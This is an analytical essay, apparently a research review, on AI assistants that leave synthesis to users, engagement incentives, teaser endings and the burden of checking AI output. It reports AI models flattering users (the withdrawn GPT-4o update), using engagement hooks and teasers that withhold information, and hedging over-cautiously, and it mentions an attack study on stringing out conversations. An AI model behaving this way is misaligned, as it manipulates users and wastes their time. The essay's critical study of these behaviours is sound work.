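Nobody assigned the participants to orderly or disorderly conversations, so a third factor, such as the user's weak grasp of valuation, could have produced both the disorder and the poor grades. Someone who doesn't know the order of steps in a valuation will jump between subtasks, write prompts too vague for ChatGPT to interpret reliably, and hand in a worse report. The finding about users who skipped earlier steps fits this explanation well. The baseline for each person removes some of the problem, because with about 36 subtasks per participant the model mostly compares people with themselves. But it can't account for uneven skill within one person, who may be strong on cash flows and weak on taxes.

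Hard subtasks are another possible explanation, because they could both confuse the analyst and lead ChatGPT to wander. Lepine and colleagues adjust for difficulty using an intrinsic load score, but they acknowledge that the score may miss some of it.

It is also uncertain how well the scores capture mental effort. Extraneous load correlated in the expected direction with standard readability measures, but only moderately, at about 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It correlated at 0.30 with a language model's estimate of load. One would expect moderate correlations if the score also captures the order of the conversation, which readability formulas ignore. But the participants never rated their effort or responded to a reaction-time probe, so nobody knows whether they felt or carried more load when the score was high.

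All the results also come from one valuation and one model, which newer models have since surpassed. Lepine and colleagues argue that training methods remain similar and that the problem may grow with more capable models. One of the articles they cite for this, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes designers starting to write code and engineers spending more time reviewing it. That people take on more work is little evidence of whether the answers are well organised. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (October 2026) is more relevant. It describes current models as still prone to long, exhaustive answers even when users ask for something narrow, though it did not measure how this affects the reader's work.

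Experiments from 2026 avoid only some of these problems. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people who had a complex conversation with a chatbot before making a decision rated its mental demand at 3.28 on average, against 1.97 after a simple conversation. They also took longer to decide. This shows that a conversation can raise load, but the complex version added arithmetic and things to remember, so it was more difficult as well as harder to follow. White and colleagues compared programming with and without AI, rather than orderly with disorderly answers. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which longer dialogue and more information increased load and made people more inclined to stop using the assistant, though this isolates the effect of volume better than the effect of order.

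None of these studies repeats the valuation or tests its central result. To test it, researchers would have to give professionals the same facts and advice from ChatGPT, in a tidy or scattered order chosen at random, and compare their reports. Until someone does, the association between task switching and poor work is a good reason to suspect that switching harms the work, but the -0.47 does not show how much grades would improve if assistants stopped switching.

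### Keeping unrequested help to the current step

Lepine and colleagues propose "precision proactivity". An assistant would still volunteer information, but only what the user's current step needs, and address one or two issues at a time. When a prompt is long and muddled, it would simplify and put the steps in order instead of answering every part at full length. The advice matters most for less experienced users, whose grades fell most as disorder increased.

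Their earlier analysis of the same valuations gives the idea some support. It treated each message as one unit of attention, shared equally among the subtasks the message mentioned, and counted a subtask as familiar once its total reached a quarter. A reply that mentioned eight subtasks gave each only an eighth, too little by itself to make any familiar. The odds of a higher grade were about 21% lower for each additional unit of average distance between a subtask and familiar subtasks. The researchers could not tell whether people struggled to use distant information or had never planned to spend much time on those subtasks.

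Studies of other kinds of work also suggest that fit matters more than whether the user asked for help. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, found that programmers interpreted unrequested suggestions faster than help they had asked for. The comparison somewhat favours unrequested help, which tended to be code that was ready to apply, whereas people often asked for help when they wanted information. Lepine and colleagues cite a less favourable study by Pu and colleagues, in which a proactive programming assistant saved interpretation time but interrupted people's work more.

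Timing can greatly affect whether users accept a suggestion, even when the content is identical. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 18 users accepted the same suggestions three times as often at moments they found appropriate (such as after expressing frustration) as at moments they found inappropriate (such as mid-task). Writers who used a proactive assistant for a week in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) considered help well timed when it matched what they were trying to do at that moment. However, these studies measured acceptance and experience, and people can welcome a suggestion that doesn't improve their work.

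A strict limit would also have drawbacks. One writer in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) felt that unrequested ideas about themes invaded their territory, but others welcomed them. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that these ideas may broaden a writer's thinking because people only request what they already have in mind. Similarly, a novice can't ask about a step they don't know exists. A workable rule would let the assistant raise anything that could change the user's current decision. It would warn the homeowner about her radiators now and leave grant applications until she has chosen a system.

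## Whether engagement is the cause

An assistant that warns the homeowner about her radiators before she thinks to ask may save her a costly mistake. But suppose it describes three heating systems and then asks whether she would like to know which one suits her house. She already asked that, and now she has to send another message to get the answer. Critics suspect that companies want the extra message. Their argument has three premises:

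1. Companies gain when people use assistants for longer or more often.
2. That gain influences how companies train models, test products or write system prompts, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user's first message.
3. The resulting behaviour leaves synthesis to the user.

A company could want people to use its assistant more and achieve this through flattery or reminders, while the assistant still finished every comparison. An assistant could also leave comparisons unfinished for reasons unrelated to revenue. So evidence for one premise does little to support the others.

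### What companies gain from extra use

OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT through subscriptions and advertising, which give it different incentives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list personal plans at $20, $100, $200 and, since September 2026, $500 a month. In April 2026, OpenAI extended ads to Australia, New Zealand and Canada, but only on the free version and on Go, a cheaper paid plan.

Every extra message from a free user is another chance to show an ad. But a subscriber pays the same however many messages they send, so each extra reply adds to OpenAI's computing costs without adding revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it more than expected. OpenAI also limits use and moves people who reach the limit to a smaller model, which would make little sense if it wanted every conversation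 to run as long as possible. Its coding product is a partial exception, because customers can buy credits after using up their allowance.

Both kinds of revenue depend on people coming back, and many people use ChatGPT only lightly. MediaCat UK, a marketing news site, cites OpenAI data showing that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day on average. The analyst Benedict Evans described this usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep". OpenAI therefore has a clear reason to want people to use ChatGPT more often.

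But an assistant designed for frequent use would answer differently from one designed for long conversations. A homeowner who gets a sound recommendation in one message may come back next week with a question about tax. If getting the recommendation takes five messages, the conversation is longer, but she has a reason to try another assistant. A company gains from withholding the synthesis only if it benefits from the extra messages and the annoyance doesn't drive users away. Companies also have more direct ways to increase contact. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, text some users with updates they had not requested. The same month, it released a version of ChatGPT that can add findings to an answer instead of making users send another prompt to get them.

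### How the incentive could reach a model

The incentive could influence an assistant's behaviour in several ways. In preference training, a developer trains a model to give the answers that people, or models imitating them, rate higher. If the developer also counted longer conversations or return visits as success, the model would learn whatever produced them. In an A/B test, a company gives groups of users different versions and keeps the one with better results, so it can select for engagement without training for it. Someone can also write an instruction into the system prompt to encourage engagement.

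The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew the update on 29 April because the model had become too agreeable. Fortune called the flattery a likely result of optimising for engagement, and the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that OpenAI had been comparing personalities in A/B tests and that a more flattering one had won.

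Later reporting supported much of that guess. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported, citing four OpenAI employees, that users in A/B tests preferred one candidate for the update and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off about this version, but the company released it anyway. This is the strongest evidence that engagement data has influenced which model people get. It is less clear how much the return rate mattered by itself, since users also rated the answers more highly. The update's fault was also flattery, which doesn't prevent an answer from containing a complete recommendation.

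In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it looked at whether people came back to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product was useful, and that it did not judge the product by time spent or clicks. Return visits are ambiguous evidence of usefulness, because users might return because the last answer solved their problem, because they enjoyed the praise, or because they still have the problem.

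Product data can also change how much work a model does without anyone trying to prolong conversations. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent on reasoning at some settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February. A model that reasons less could plausibly do less to reconcile sources and reach fewer firm conclusions, although OpenAI published no measurements of this. If this happened, the cause would be users' preference for speed, and any effect on conversation length would be accidental.

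### Teaser endings, from complaint to correction

Critics most often cite evidence about the last line of an answer. In September 2025, The Atlantic popularised the word "chatbait" for chatbot offers and questions that keep people talking. The word covers teaser endings and proactive offers. A proactive offer is an unrequested offer to do a further, related task, such as finding local heating installers.

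By March 2026, many ChatGPT users were complaining about teasers at the end of its replies. MediaCat UK collected examples from Reddit. After giving advice on a wolf cut haircut, ChatGPT mentioned "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin it, but did not say what the mistake was. In another conversation, it offered to reveal a life-changing three-minute hack. MediaCat UK presents the teasers as a way to increase engagement. It cites OpenAI's need for more regular users as evidence, but offers nothing about how the company made the decision.

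OpenAI responded in its release note of 16 March, promising that GPT-5.3 Instant would use a better tone for follow-ups and fewer phrases that sound like teasers, such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI did not explain where the phrasing came from or say how common it had been. The examples also combine the two habits, since "If you want" can introduce an ordinary proactive offer, like those that end several of the sample answers OpenAI had published with the model on 3 March.

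In TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026), the site's senior AI editor described the phrases as designed to keep people in the conversation, and reported seeing a difference the day after the announcement. In May, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with a new default model, and in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) it promised less wordy answers with fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. But in *Serious Report*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a high school teacher wrote that GPT-5.6 kept adding follow-up suggestions, to the point of disrupting normal use.

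The speed of the correction could mean that nobody at OpenAI wanted the teasers, or that the company tried a tactic that drove users away. Outsiders can't tell which without internal documents.

A teaser can also leave less synthesis undone than it seems to. In the wolf-cut answer, ChatGPT withheld a fact, or at least promised one. The user has to ask for it but doesn't have to combine anything. Proactive offers also differ in whether they leave synthesis undone. If the homeowner has asked which system to install, "Would you like me to say which is best for your house?" shows that the assistant left out the synthesis, while "Would you like help finding an installer?" can follow a complete recommendation. A count of offers includes both kinds, so it can overstate how often assistants leave out the synthesis.

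### A test without a system prompt

Some users blamed the teasers on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its answers. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, posted in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues against that explanation. Its author sent questions directly to the models without a system prompt, including "How can I rake my yard?", which had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. No teasers appeared in 450 runs with various GPT-5 models.

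The author then gave eight models from three companies a random selection of questions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of everyday requests. Another model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the answers and labelled three as bait. The author read those three and disagreed, so the final count was 0 out of 864, but proactive offers were common in some models.

| Model | Answers | Proactive offers | Teaser rate that zero cases can't rule out |
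|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 1.5% |

The last column gives the highest teaser rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero. If a model ends a share p of its answers with a teaser, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the column shows the p that makes this chance 5%. For Claude Opus 4.6, with only 33 answers, that rate is nearly 9%. For the yard question it is below 0.7%, but those 450 runs cover only one question.

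The author had other reasons to suspect the system prompt. Complaints about several models on the ChatGPT website seemed to start at about the same time. The yard question still produced a teaser on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can change the instructions for several models in an afternoon, but retraining them all at once would take much more work. The author admits that the timing is inferred from when people complained on Twitter, and that training may have given the models a tendency that a small change in instructions was enough to bring out.

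The inference is reasonable, but the author did not run the same model with and without ChatGPT's system prompt, which would have settled the question. The website can also differ from direct access in other ways, such as the exact model version or memory of earlier chats. OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT's personality through the system prompt in January 2026, and said so in the title of that note. It described the March change only as an update to the model. A change to the system prompt is therefore the most likely trigger, but this has not been established.

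Even proof that the system prompt was responsible wouldn't establish the motive. An employee might have instructed the model to keep people talking, or might have asked it to suggest a helpful next step, which it then did in the style of an advertisement. The LessWrong author thinks the effect was unexpected.

The figures for proactive offers may be more informative about training. The models had no system prompt, so the habit must come from the models themselves. The rate also varies among OpenAI's models, from 19% for GPT-5.3 Chat to 71% for GPT-5.4 mini, although the company's commercial interests are the same for both. The comparison is rough because the models answered different numbers of questions, and possibly different questions.

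The counting method also matters. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found soft follow-up offers in only 4.31% of GPT-5.4's answers to 383 purchase-oriented prompts. It counted offers using a list of phrases, which would miss unusual wording, and shopping questions may invite fewer offers than everyday requests.

### Engagement hooks in casual conversation

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests a much broader set of tactics. Its benchmark checks whether models follow a code of conduct that the researchers developed with psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. One requirement forbids "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include deliberately withholding information, expressing excitement at the user's return, saying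 "I'm always here for you", and ending the answer to a purely factual question with a warm line.

The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages to which ChatGPT's reply had broken the code. They had other models rewrite near misses to make violations more likely, and had three older models answer the messages too. Each requirement that a reply broke became a check for every model they tested. This produced 969 messages and 3,147 checks. About 510 of the checks (16.2%) concern engagement hooks. Twenty-six models then answered the messages without a system prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers.

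Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, broke 36.3% of the checks for engagement hooks. Giving it a large allowance for reasoning before it answered made little difference (34.1%). Grok 4.7, released by xAI in September 2026, had the lowest rate, more than 50 percentage points below the worst model. The researchers chose messages that had already provoked violations or seemed likely to, so the 36.3% figure doesn't mean that a third of Claude's ordinary answers contain a hook.

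The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the answers it checked for them, and GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same answers. In a sample of 20 answers, pairs of human annotators agreed on 19, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human labels 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. When Huang and colleagues rephrased users' messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on engagement hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other requirement. The ranking of models on the whole code was much more stable across judges than any single rate.

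Engagement hooks were especially common later in conversations. The researchers examined WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the code but a later one broke it. Of the 273 violations that remained after a manual review, 126 were engagement hooks.

These models had no system prompt, so training must be able to produce engagement hooks in this broad sense. The count of zero on LessWrong is compatible with this, because the author looked only for bait and asked mostly practical questions. It doesn't follow that anyone trained the models for engagement. Huang and colleagues note that people reliably respond well to warmth and flattery, so a model can learn both from ordinary ratings.

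The benchmark can't test whether responses with hooks leave synthesis undone, because the researchers deliberately kept casual conversation and discarded factual questions, writing tasks and programming, where users are likely to need material combined. Cliffhangers are the type of hook closest to unfinished synthesis, but the researchers report no separate figure for them.

Other research on long conversations also concerns emotion more than unfinished work. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined people who exchanged very large numbers of messages with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and attachment may cause both the romantic messages and the length. Withholding a full answer can also prolong a conversation.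 *Asking Forever* (2026), a study of attacks on models, includes instructions for keeping a conversation going without ever fully answering the request, but a technique for attackers isn't evidence of what companies do.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against pursuing engagement for its own sake. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives", which bars models from treating goals such as raising OpenAI's revenue as ends in themselves. That October, it added another, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In January 2026, when it announced its plans for advertising, OpenAI promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

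In a constitution for Claude published the same month, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but they need a different kind of help if they have said they want to improve.

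These documents are evidence against the idea that the companies openly instruct their models to prolong conversations needlessly. They are weaker evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after the constitution, and the model still failed more than a third of the engagement-hook checks in EUDAIMONIA. Engagement could also still influence which version of a model a company chooses. OpenAI can truthfully say that it doesn't optimise for time spent and still prefer the version that more people return to. Finally, a rule against seeking engagement doesn't require an assistant to finish a comparison for the user.

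### Causes that need no engagement motive

Unfinished synthesis could also come from ordinary features of training, from caution or from what users ask for. Preference training can favour long answers. Human raters, or models imitating them, compare two answers to the same request. A separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that model. If raters tend to prefer longer answers because they look more thorough, the assistant learns to add material. A rater who isn't buying a boiler may not notice that thorough descriptions of three boilers leave the buyer without a recommendation.

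There is good evidence of a preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement that preference training normally brings. Dubois and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be wordy, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

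Both results are old, and developers now try to correct for length. OpenAI said in late May 2026 that a further update to GPT-5.5 Instant had reduced overly long and bullet-heavy answers. But the preference for length would explain overlong answers better than missing conclusions. A long answer can still be decisive, and in the conversations Wang and colleagues studied, longer answers went with fewer repeated prompts.

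Another possible cause is that developers often train models by rewarding one reply at a time. The reward then depends on how good a reply looks when it arrives and leaves out the follow-up messages the user has to send to make it usable. This training doesn't reward a model for saving the user that later work, or for asking a useful question first if raters prefer an immediate answer.

Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *CollabLLM*. For each possible reply, they simulated how the conversation might continue and scored the result. The score rose if the user's task turned out well and if a judging model rated the assistant as helpful to work with, and fell as the conversation used more text. Models trained on these scores performed 18.5% better on average on tasks such as writing documents together. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and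 people spent 10.4% less time.

This shows that scoring whole conversations can reduce the work users do. It doesn't show how much of today's missing synthesis comes from single-reply training, since the researchers did not count omitted conclusions and companies rarely publish their full training methods. A developer could also use the technique to train directly for engagement, by rewarding the number of messages instead of penalising length. Ordinary single-reply training doesn't reward longer conversations, so it is unlikely to teach a model to withhold conclusions deliberately unless the raters like the teaser itself.

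Caution could also produce unfinished answers. If an assistant recommends a heat pump and the house stays cold, its mistake is visible, whereas an accurate description of three heating systems gives nobody a false sentence to point to. Raters and safety tests can penalise a bad recommendation more easily than a missing one, so a model may learn to list options and add qualifications. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it said GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats.

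*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* provides a small piece of evidence from 71 purchase requests that contained a phrase suggesting a personal constraint, such as "for my". Only 15 answers used a phrase from the study's list of recommendation wording, while 37 contained a qualification, and none used its phrases for completing a purchase. The paper notes that "for my" doesn't guarantee that the user gave enough information, and many of the qualifications may have been appropriate. The pattern still fits caution better than an attempt to make money from shoppers, because an assistant built to sell would presumably recommend products more readily.

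An assistant may also appear to avoid committing to an answer because the request is unclear. Without information about what the user cares about, a list can cover more possibilities than a single choice. In May 2026, OpenAI published two models' answers to a user who asked which new tea place to try. GPT-5.3 Instant had only the user's location, San Francisco, and listed seven places without choosing one. GPT-5.5 Instant used earlier chats about the user's tastes to list four, then narrowed them to one for everyday visits and one for a special occasion. OpenAI chose this single example to promote its product, and the two models differ in more than their access to earlier chats.

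Experiments in which a request arrives in pieces, such as those by Laban and colleagues, give stronger evidence that the form of a request affects the quality of the answer, but the effect is mostly to make answers wrong rather than incomplete. An unclear request also doesn't excuse an assistant that already has the facts it needs, as in the heating case.

### How to test the link directly

Each explanation implies a different pattern. If caution is the main cause, assistants should omit conclusions more often when answering questions about medicines than about headphones. If unclear requests are the cause, assistants should give a conclusion once the missing facts are added. If the cause is a preference for length, the problem should shrink when developers train on ratings that correct for length, and if it is single-reply training, the problem should shrink when they score whole conversations.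 If the cause is an engagement motive, conclusions should be missing even when the request is clear, complete and low-risk, and missing more often in versions that a company selected for their effect on use. That pattern would be harder to explain by the other causes.

No published study appears to have tested that last prediction. The reporting on GPT-4o connects return rates to the choice of a model, but the fault it describes is flattery. The LessWrong test counted offers without checking whether the answer before each offer was complete, and Huang and colleagues left out the relevant kinds of request. The argument from engagement therefore has good support for its claim about incentives, some support for its claim about product decisions, and almost none for its claim that those decisions leave synthesis to users.

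A direct test would compare two versions of the same assistant, one chosen using engagement data and one chosen without it. Both would answer the same requests, and judges who didn't know which version wrote each answer would check it against the four conditions for synthesis left to the user. The companies already have the versions and the usage data. Outside researchers could run a smaller experiment by testing one model with and without a product's system prompt, then checking the body of each answer as well as its last line.

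## The burden of checking work one did not do

Even if assistants always did the whole synthesis, the homeowner would still have to check it. She can't tell from reading a complete recommendation of the heat pump whether the running costs use this year's electricity price, or whether the assistant overlooked a grant for pellet boilers. The time and attention this checking takes are her verification burden.

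When an assistant leaves synthesis to the user, the answer has a gap that a judge can find by comparing it with the request. The burden of verification also depends on who reads the answer and what they will do with it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a commentary on AI in scientific research, points out that an answer's length is a poor guide to this burden. A brief reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. A novice may also need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes.

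People who do the synthesis themselves do part of the checking along the way. If the homeowner compares three descriptions, she learns which figures matter and where they came from, but if she gets only the conclusion, she has to reconstruct the comparison before she can judge it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific publishing, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. An assistant can therefore finish the synthesis and still leave the user a lot of checking, unless it also shows how it reached the result.

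The burden also falls more heavily on people whom the models serve badly. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they checked what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. People who reported more kinds of problems also tended to consult more sources, though the correlation was weak (0.147). Expensive mobile data and a shortage of local reference material can make each check harder for them than for the homeowner.

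### Why checking has no obvious end

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, discusses the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), a November article on the Kansas Press Association's website. She describes it as the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that a person has partly delegated but is still responsible for, and cites a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems for the term. The engineer David Woods described this problem in 1985 when writing about earlier automated systems.

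People usually know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough, but checking has no obvious stopping point because the checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take. An assistant gives few clues, because it presents good and bad work with the same confidence. Feigh compares the task to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Checking is also discouraging, since an hour of it may turn up no errors, and after many such hours people may become less vigilant.

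A spot check gives less reassurance than one might expect. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who has time to check only a fraction of the claims in an AI-generated text. They ask how likely the whole text is to be acceptable if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. A simplified version of the calculation is:

chance that the text is sound after a pass = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × m)

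Here s is the chance, before the check, that the text is sound, and m is the chance that the check misses every error in a faulty text. Suppose the homeowner thinks a report on heating systems is equally likely to be sound or to contain one wrong claim, and she checks five claims at random. If the report has ten claims, she would miss the error half the time, so finding no error raises her confidence that the report is sound from 50% to 67%. If it has fifty, she would miss the error 90% of the time, and her confidence rises only to 53%.

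Widespread errors are easier to detect. If the faulty version of the fifty-claim report had ten wrong claims, five checks would miss all of them only 31% of the time, and a pass would raise the homeowner's confidence to 76%. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, a passed check is likewise worth less as the text grows and is least dependable when errors are sparse. As assistants become more accurate, the homeowner can start with more confidence, but a quick check adds less to it.

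She would do better to check where errors are most likely, if the assistant helped her find those places. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools in regulated firms, estimates that a reviewer would have to check all of a tool's output when the tool gave no indication of its confidence, because she would have no basis for skipping anything. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share she had to check fell to 49%, and the error rate stayed within the firm's tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. According to the study, the burden should not be estimated with hindsight, because someone who already knew where the errors were would have underestimated the necessary review by a factor of about 2.7.

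### When assistance saves time

An assistant saves time if prompting it, checking the answer and repairing any faults together take less time, on average, than doing the task alone:

prompting + checking + (chance of repair × repair time) < time alone

Suppose the homeowner would need 60 minutes to compare the heating systems herself. With the assistant, she spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 15 minutes checking the answer. She has a 30% chance of finding a fault, which takes 40 minutes to repair. Her expected total is 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 32 minutes, a saving of 28. Even when she finds a fault, she spends 60 minutes, the same as without the assistant.

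Now suppose the answer states a conclusion without showing the figures behind it. She has to rebuild the comparison to check it, which takes 40 minutes instead of 15. The expected total rises to 57 minutes and the saving shrinks to 3. When she finds a fault, she spends 85 minutes. If the chance of a fault were above 37.5%, she would lose time on average. The assistant did the whole synthesis in both versions, and she spends the extra 25 minutes only because she can't follow what it did.

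This calculation ends with the repair, but Feigh points out that finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking. If every repaired answer needed a full recheck, with the same 30% chance of another fault, the expected total would be about 44 minutes with the short check and 79 with the long one, which would be slower than working alone. Those totals are probably too high, because the user can usually focus a recheck on what changed.

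Errors that the check misses can do harm that far outweighs the time spent checking. The expected harm is the chance that an error goes unnoticed multiplied by the harm it does later, expressed in minutes. This has to be counted for working alone as well, because people also make mistakes without AI. Suppose an error goes unnoticed in 5% of cases after the 15-minute check, in 1% after the 40-minute check and in 2% when the homeowner works alone.

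| Approach | Expected minutes before unnoticed errors | Total if an unnoticed error costs 1 hour | Total if an unnoticed error costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with 15-minute check | 32 | 35 | 152 |
| Assistant with 40-minute check | 57 | 58 | 81 |
| Working alone | 60 | 61 | 108 |

The short check is clearly the best of the three if a mistake wastes an hour, but the worst if it wastes a working week, in which case the long check is best. Repairing the few extra faults the long check would find would add less than two minutes and wouldn't change the order. The percentages are invented, and people seldom know how many errors their own checks miss.

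The model does suggest a rule for stopping. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the time one expects to lose to unnoticed errors by more than a minute. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose an easier rule to apply. They use the term "verification debt" for checking not yet done when someone starts to rely on a claim. Because nobody can verify everything, they recommend checking only the claims that the next important decision depends on, and having an accountable person explicitly accept whatever remains unchecked. The homeowner would check the radiators and the electricity price before ordering a heat pump, but not the average lifespan of pellet boilers.

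Law is one field where unnoticed errors do serious damage. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that lawyers' duties of honesty to the court oblige them to check AI output by hand, and that the more time they save by using AI, the more checking they take on. The net value of AI to lawyers would then often be negligible. The paper argues from professional duties and does not measure how long the checking takes. Its argument is most convincing for claims about what a court decided, where a single invented case can ruin a filing. A lawyer who asks an assistant to shorten a letter to a client has much less to check.

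Users don't always check an AI assistant's work, even when they have reason to. Scientific American reports that invented material keeps turning up in court filings, although lawyers should know the risk by now. It also describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify source summaries but had no significant effect on how often they checked the maths.

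### What workers report

Surveys give some idea of how this work feels, but not how long it takes. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. For each task, they also rated whether six kinds of thinking took more or less effort with AI than without it.

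| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

*Percentages leave out tasks for which the participant considered that kind of thinking irrelevant.*

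Evaluation was the kind of thinking least likely to become easier with AI, and about three times as likely as any other kind to become harder. This fits the idea that AI turns some of the work of producing into checking. But even for evaluation, most ratings were of reduced effort. People also found it easier to put ideas together with AI in three-quarters of the relevant tasks, which counts against the strongest version of the complaint about missing synthesis. However, they were comparing AI with no AI at all, so an assistant could get that rating by doing only half the synthesis.

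In their written comments, participants described spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it. They also described spending less effort on solving a problem than on fitting the AI's response into their own work, which Lee and colleagues call "response integration". An auditor who asked ChatGPT to summarise her experience for her CV had to remove regulations that didn't apply in her country. A participant who used AI to write code found that making it fit the existing code was "more effort than just doing it myself in the end".

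Integration is partly verification and partly synthesis that the assistant left unfinished. The auditor had to discover that the regulations were irrelevant, which is verification. If she told ChatGPT where she worked, it could have left them out, so removing them was also synthesis left to her. The survey doesn't record enough about the prompts to separate the two.

Fifty-eight participants said they had difficulty checking the AI's responses, often because they didn't know enough about the subject, and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota explained that he used AI to save time, so he had little time to think about the result. Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds that a participant reported thinking critically. The odds were somewhat higher among participants who were more confident that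 they could do the task themselves.

All of this relies on what people remembered and how they interpreted it. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused using AI with less effort and thinking critically with less effort, especially when they liked the answer. A report of reduced effort could therefore mean that the assistant had made checking easier or that the person had checked less. The participants were also mostly young and had to be fluent in English, and the survey can't establish whether confidence in AI caused people to think less critically. People's estimates of the time they save can also be wrong. In a trial that Feigh cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had made them faster.

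Checking may also be more tiring than the time it takes would suggest. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. Intensive oversight of AI, and the larger workload that came with it, were associated with trouble focusing, slower decisions and headaches. People with brain fry also reported more errors and a stronger intention to leave their jobs. By contrast, people who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout.

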